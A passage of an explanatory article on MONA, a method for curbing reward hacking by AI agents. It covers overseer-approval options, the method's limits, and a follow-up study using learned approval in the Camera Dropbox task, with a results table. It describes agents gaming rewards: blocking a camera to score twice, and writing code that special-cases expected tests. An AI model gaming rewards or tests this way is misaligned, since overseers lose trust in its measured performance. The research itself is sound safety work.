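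The approval was now an accurate value for a known policy, the fixed model's, but it also included the reward from the exploit. MONA's protection depends on the approval reflecting what the overseer expects and can understand, not what happens. Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of options. In the safest, the overseer judges whether an action would help them complete the task themselves. In a less restrictive one, the overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues. At the other extreme, the overseer runs the agent to the end and rewards the result, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

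Under this restriction, the agent will miss good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which expert players first took for a mistake. They expect MONA, almost by definition, to get less measured reward than ordinary training. In January 2025 they didn't recommend it for the systems of the time, but saw it as a method for later systems whose strategies people can't reliably evaluate.

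MONA also doesn't prevent exploits that take a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that checks for each expected test and returns the right answer, so the designer has to choose steps small enough for the overseer to judge. A shorter horizon isn't always safer, and a longer one doesn't always earn more reward. In one example, an agent that looks one step ahead happens to take the best path and gets 91, while one that looks two steps ahead gets −91. An agent could also stumble into the first part of an exploit and then find the rest within its horizon.

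### Learned approval

*MONA* used approval from an ideal policy in most of its Camera Dropbox experiments, but a real overseer would often have to rely on a learned model. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) trained two simple classifiers, one to predict intended behaviour and the other to predict hacking, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval.

| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Behaves as intended |
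|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (best run) | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that Farquhar and colleagues released, and only the third is new. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and ran most settings once. The agent with learned approval usually failed to complete the task, so the absence of hacking may only mean that it hadn't learned enough to hack. Heath says that longer training could either improve performance or bring back the hacking.

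*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists MONA among the methods for dealing with deception by AI agents. It also describes how the opposite approach, rewarding only the final result of a long task, leaves the intermediate steps unconstrained and lets agents find shortcuts.
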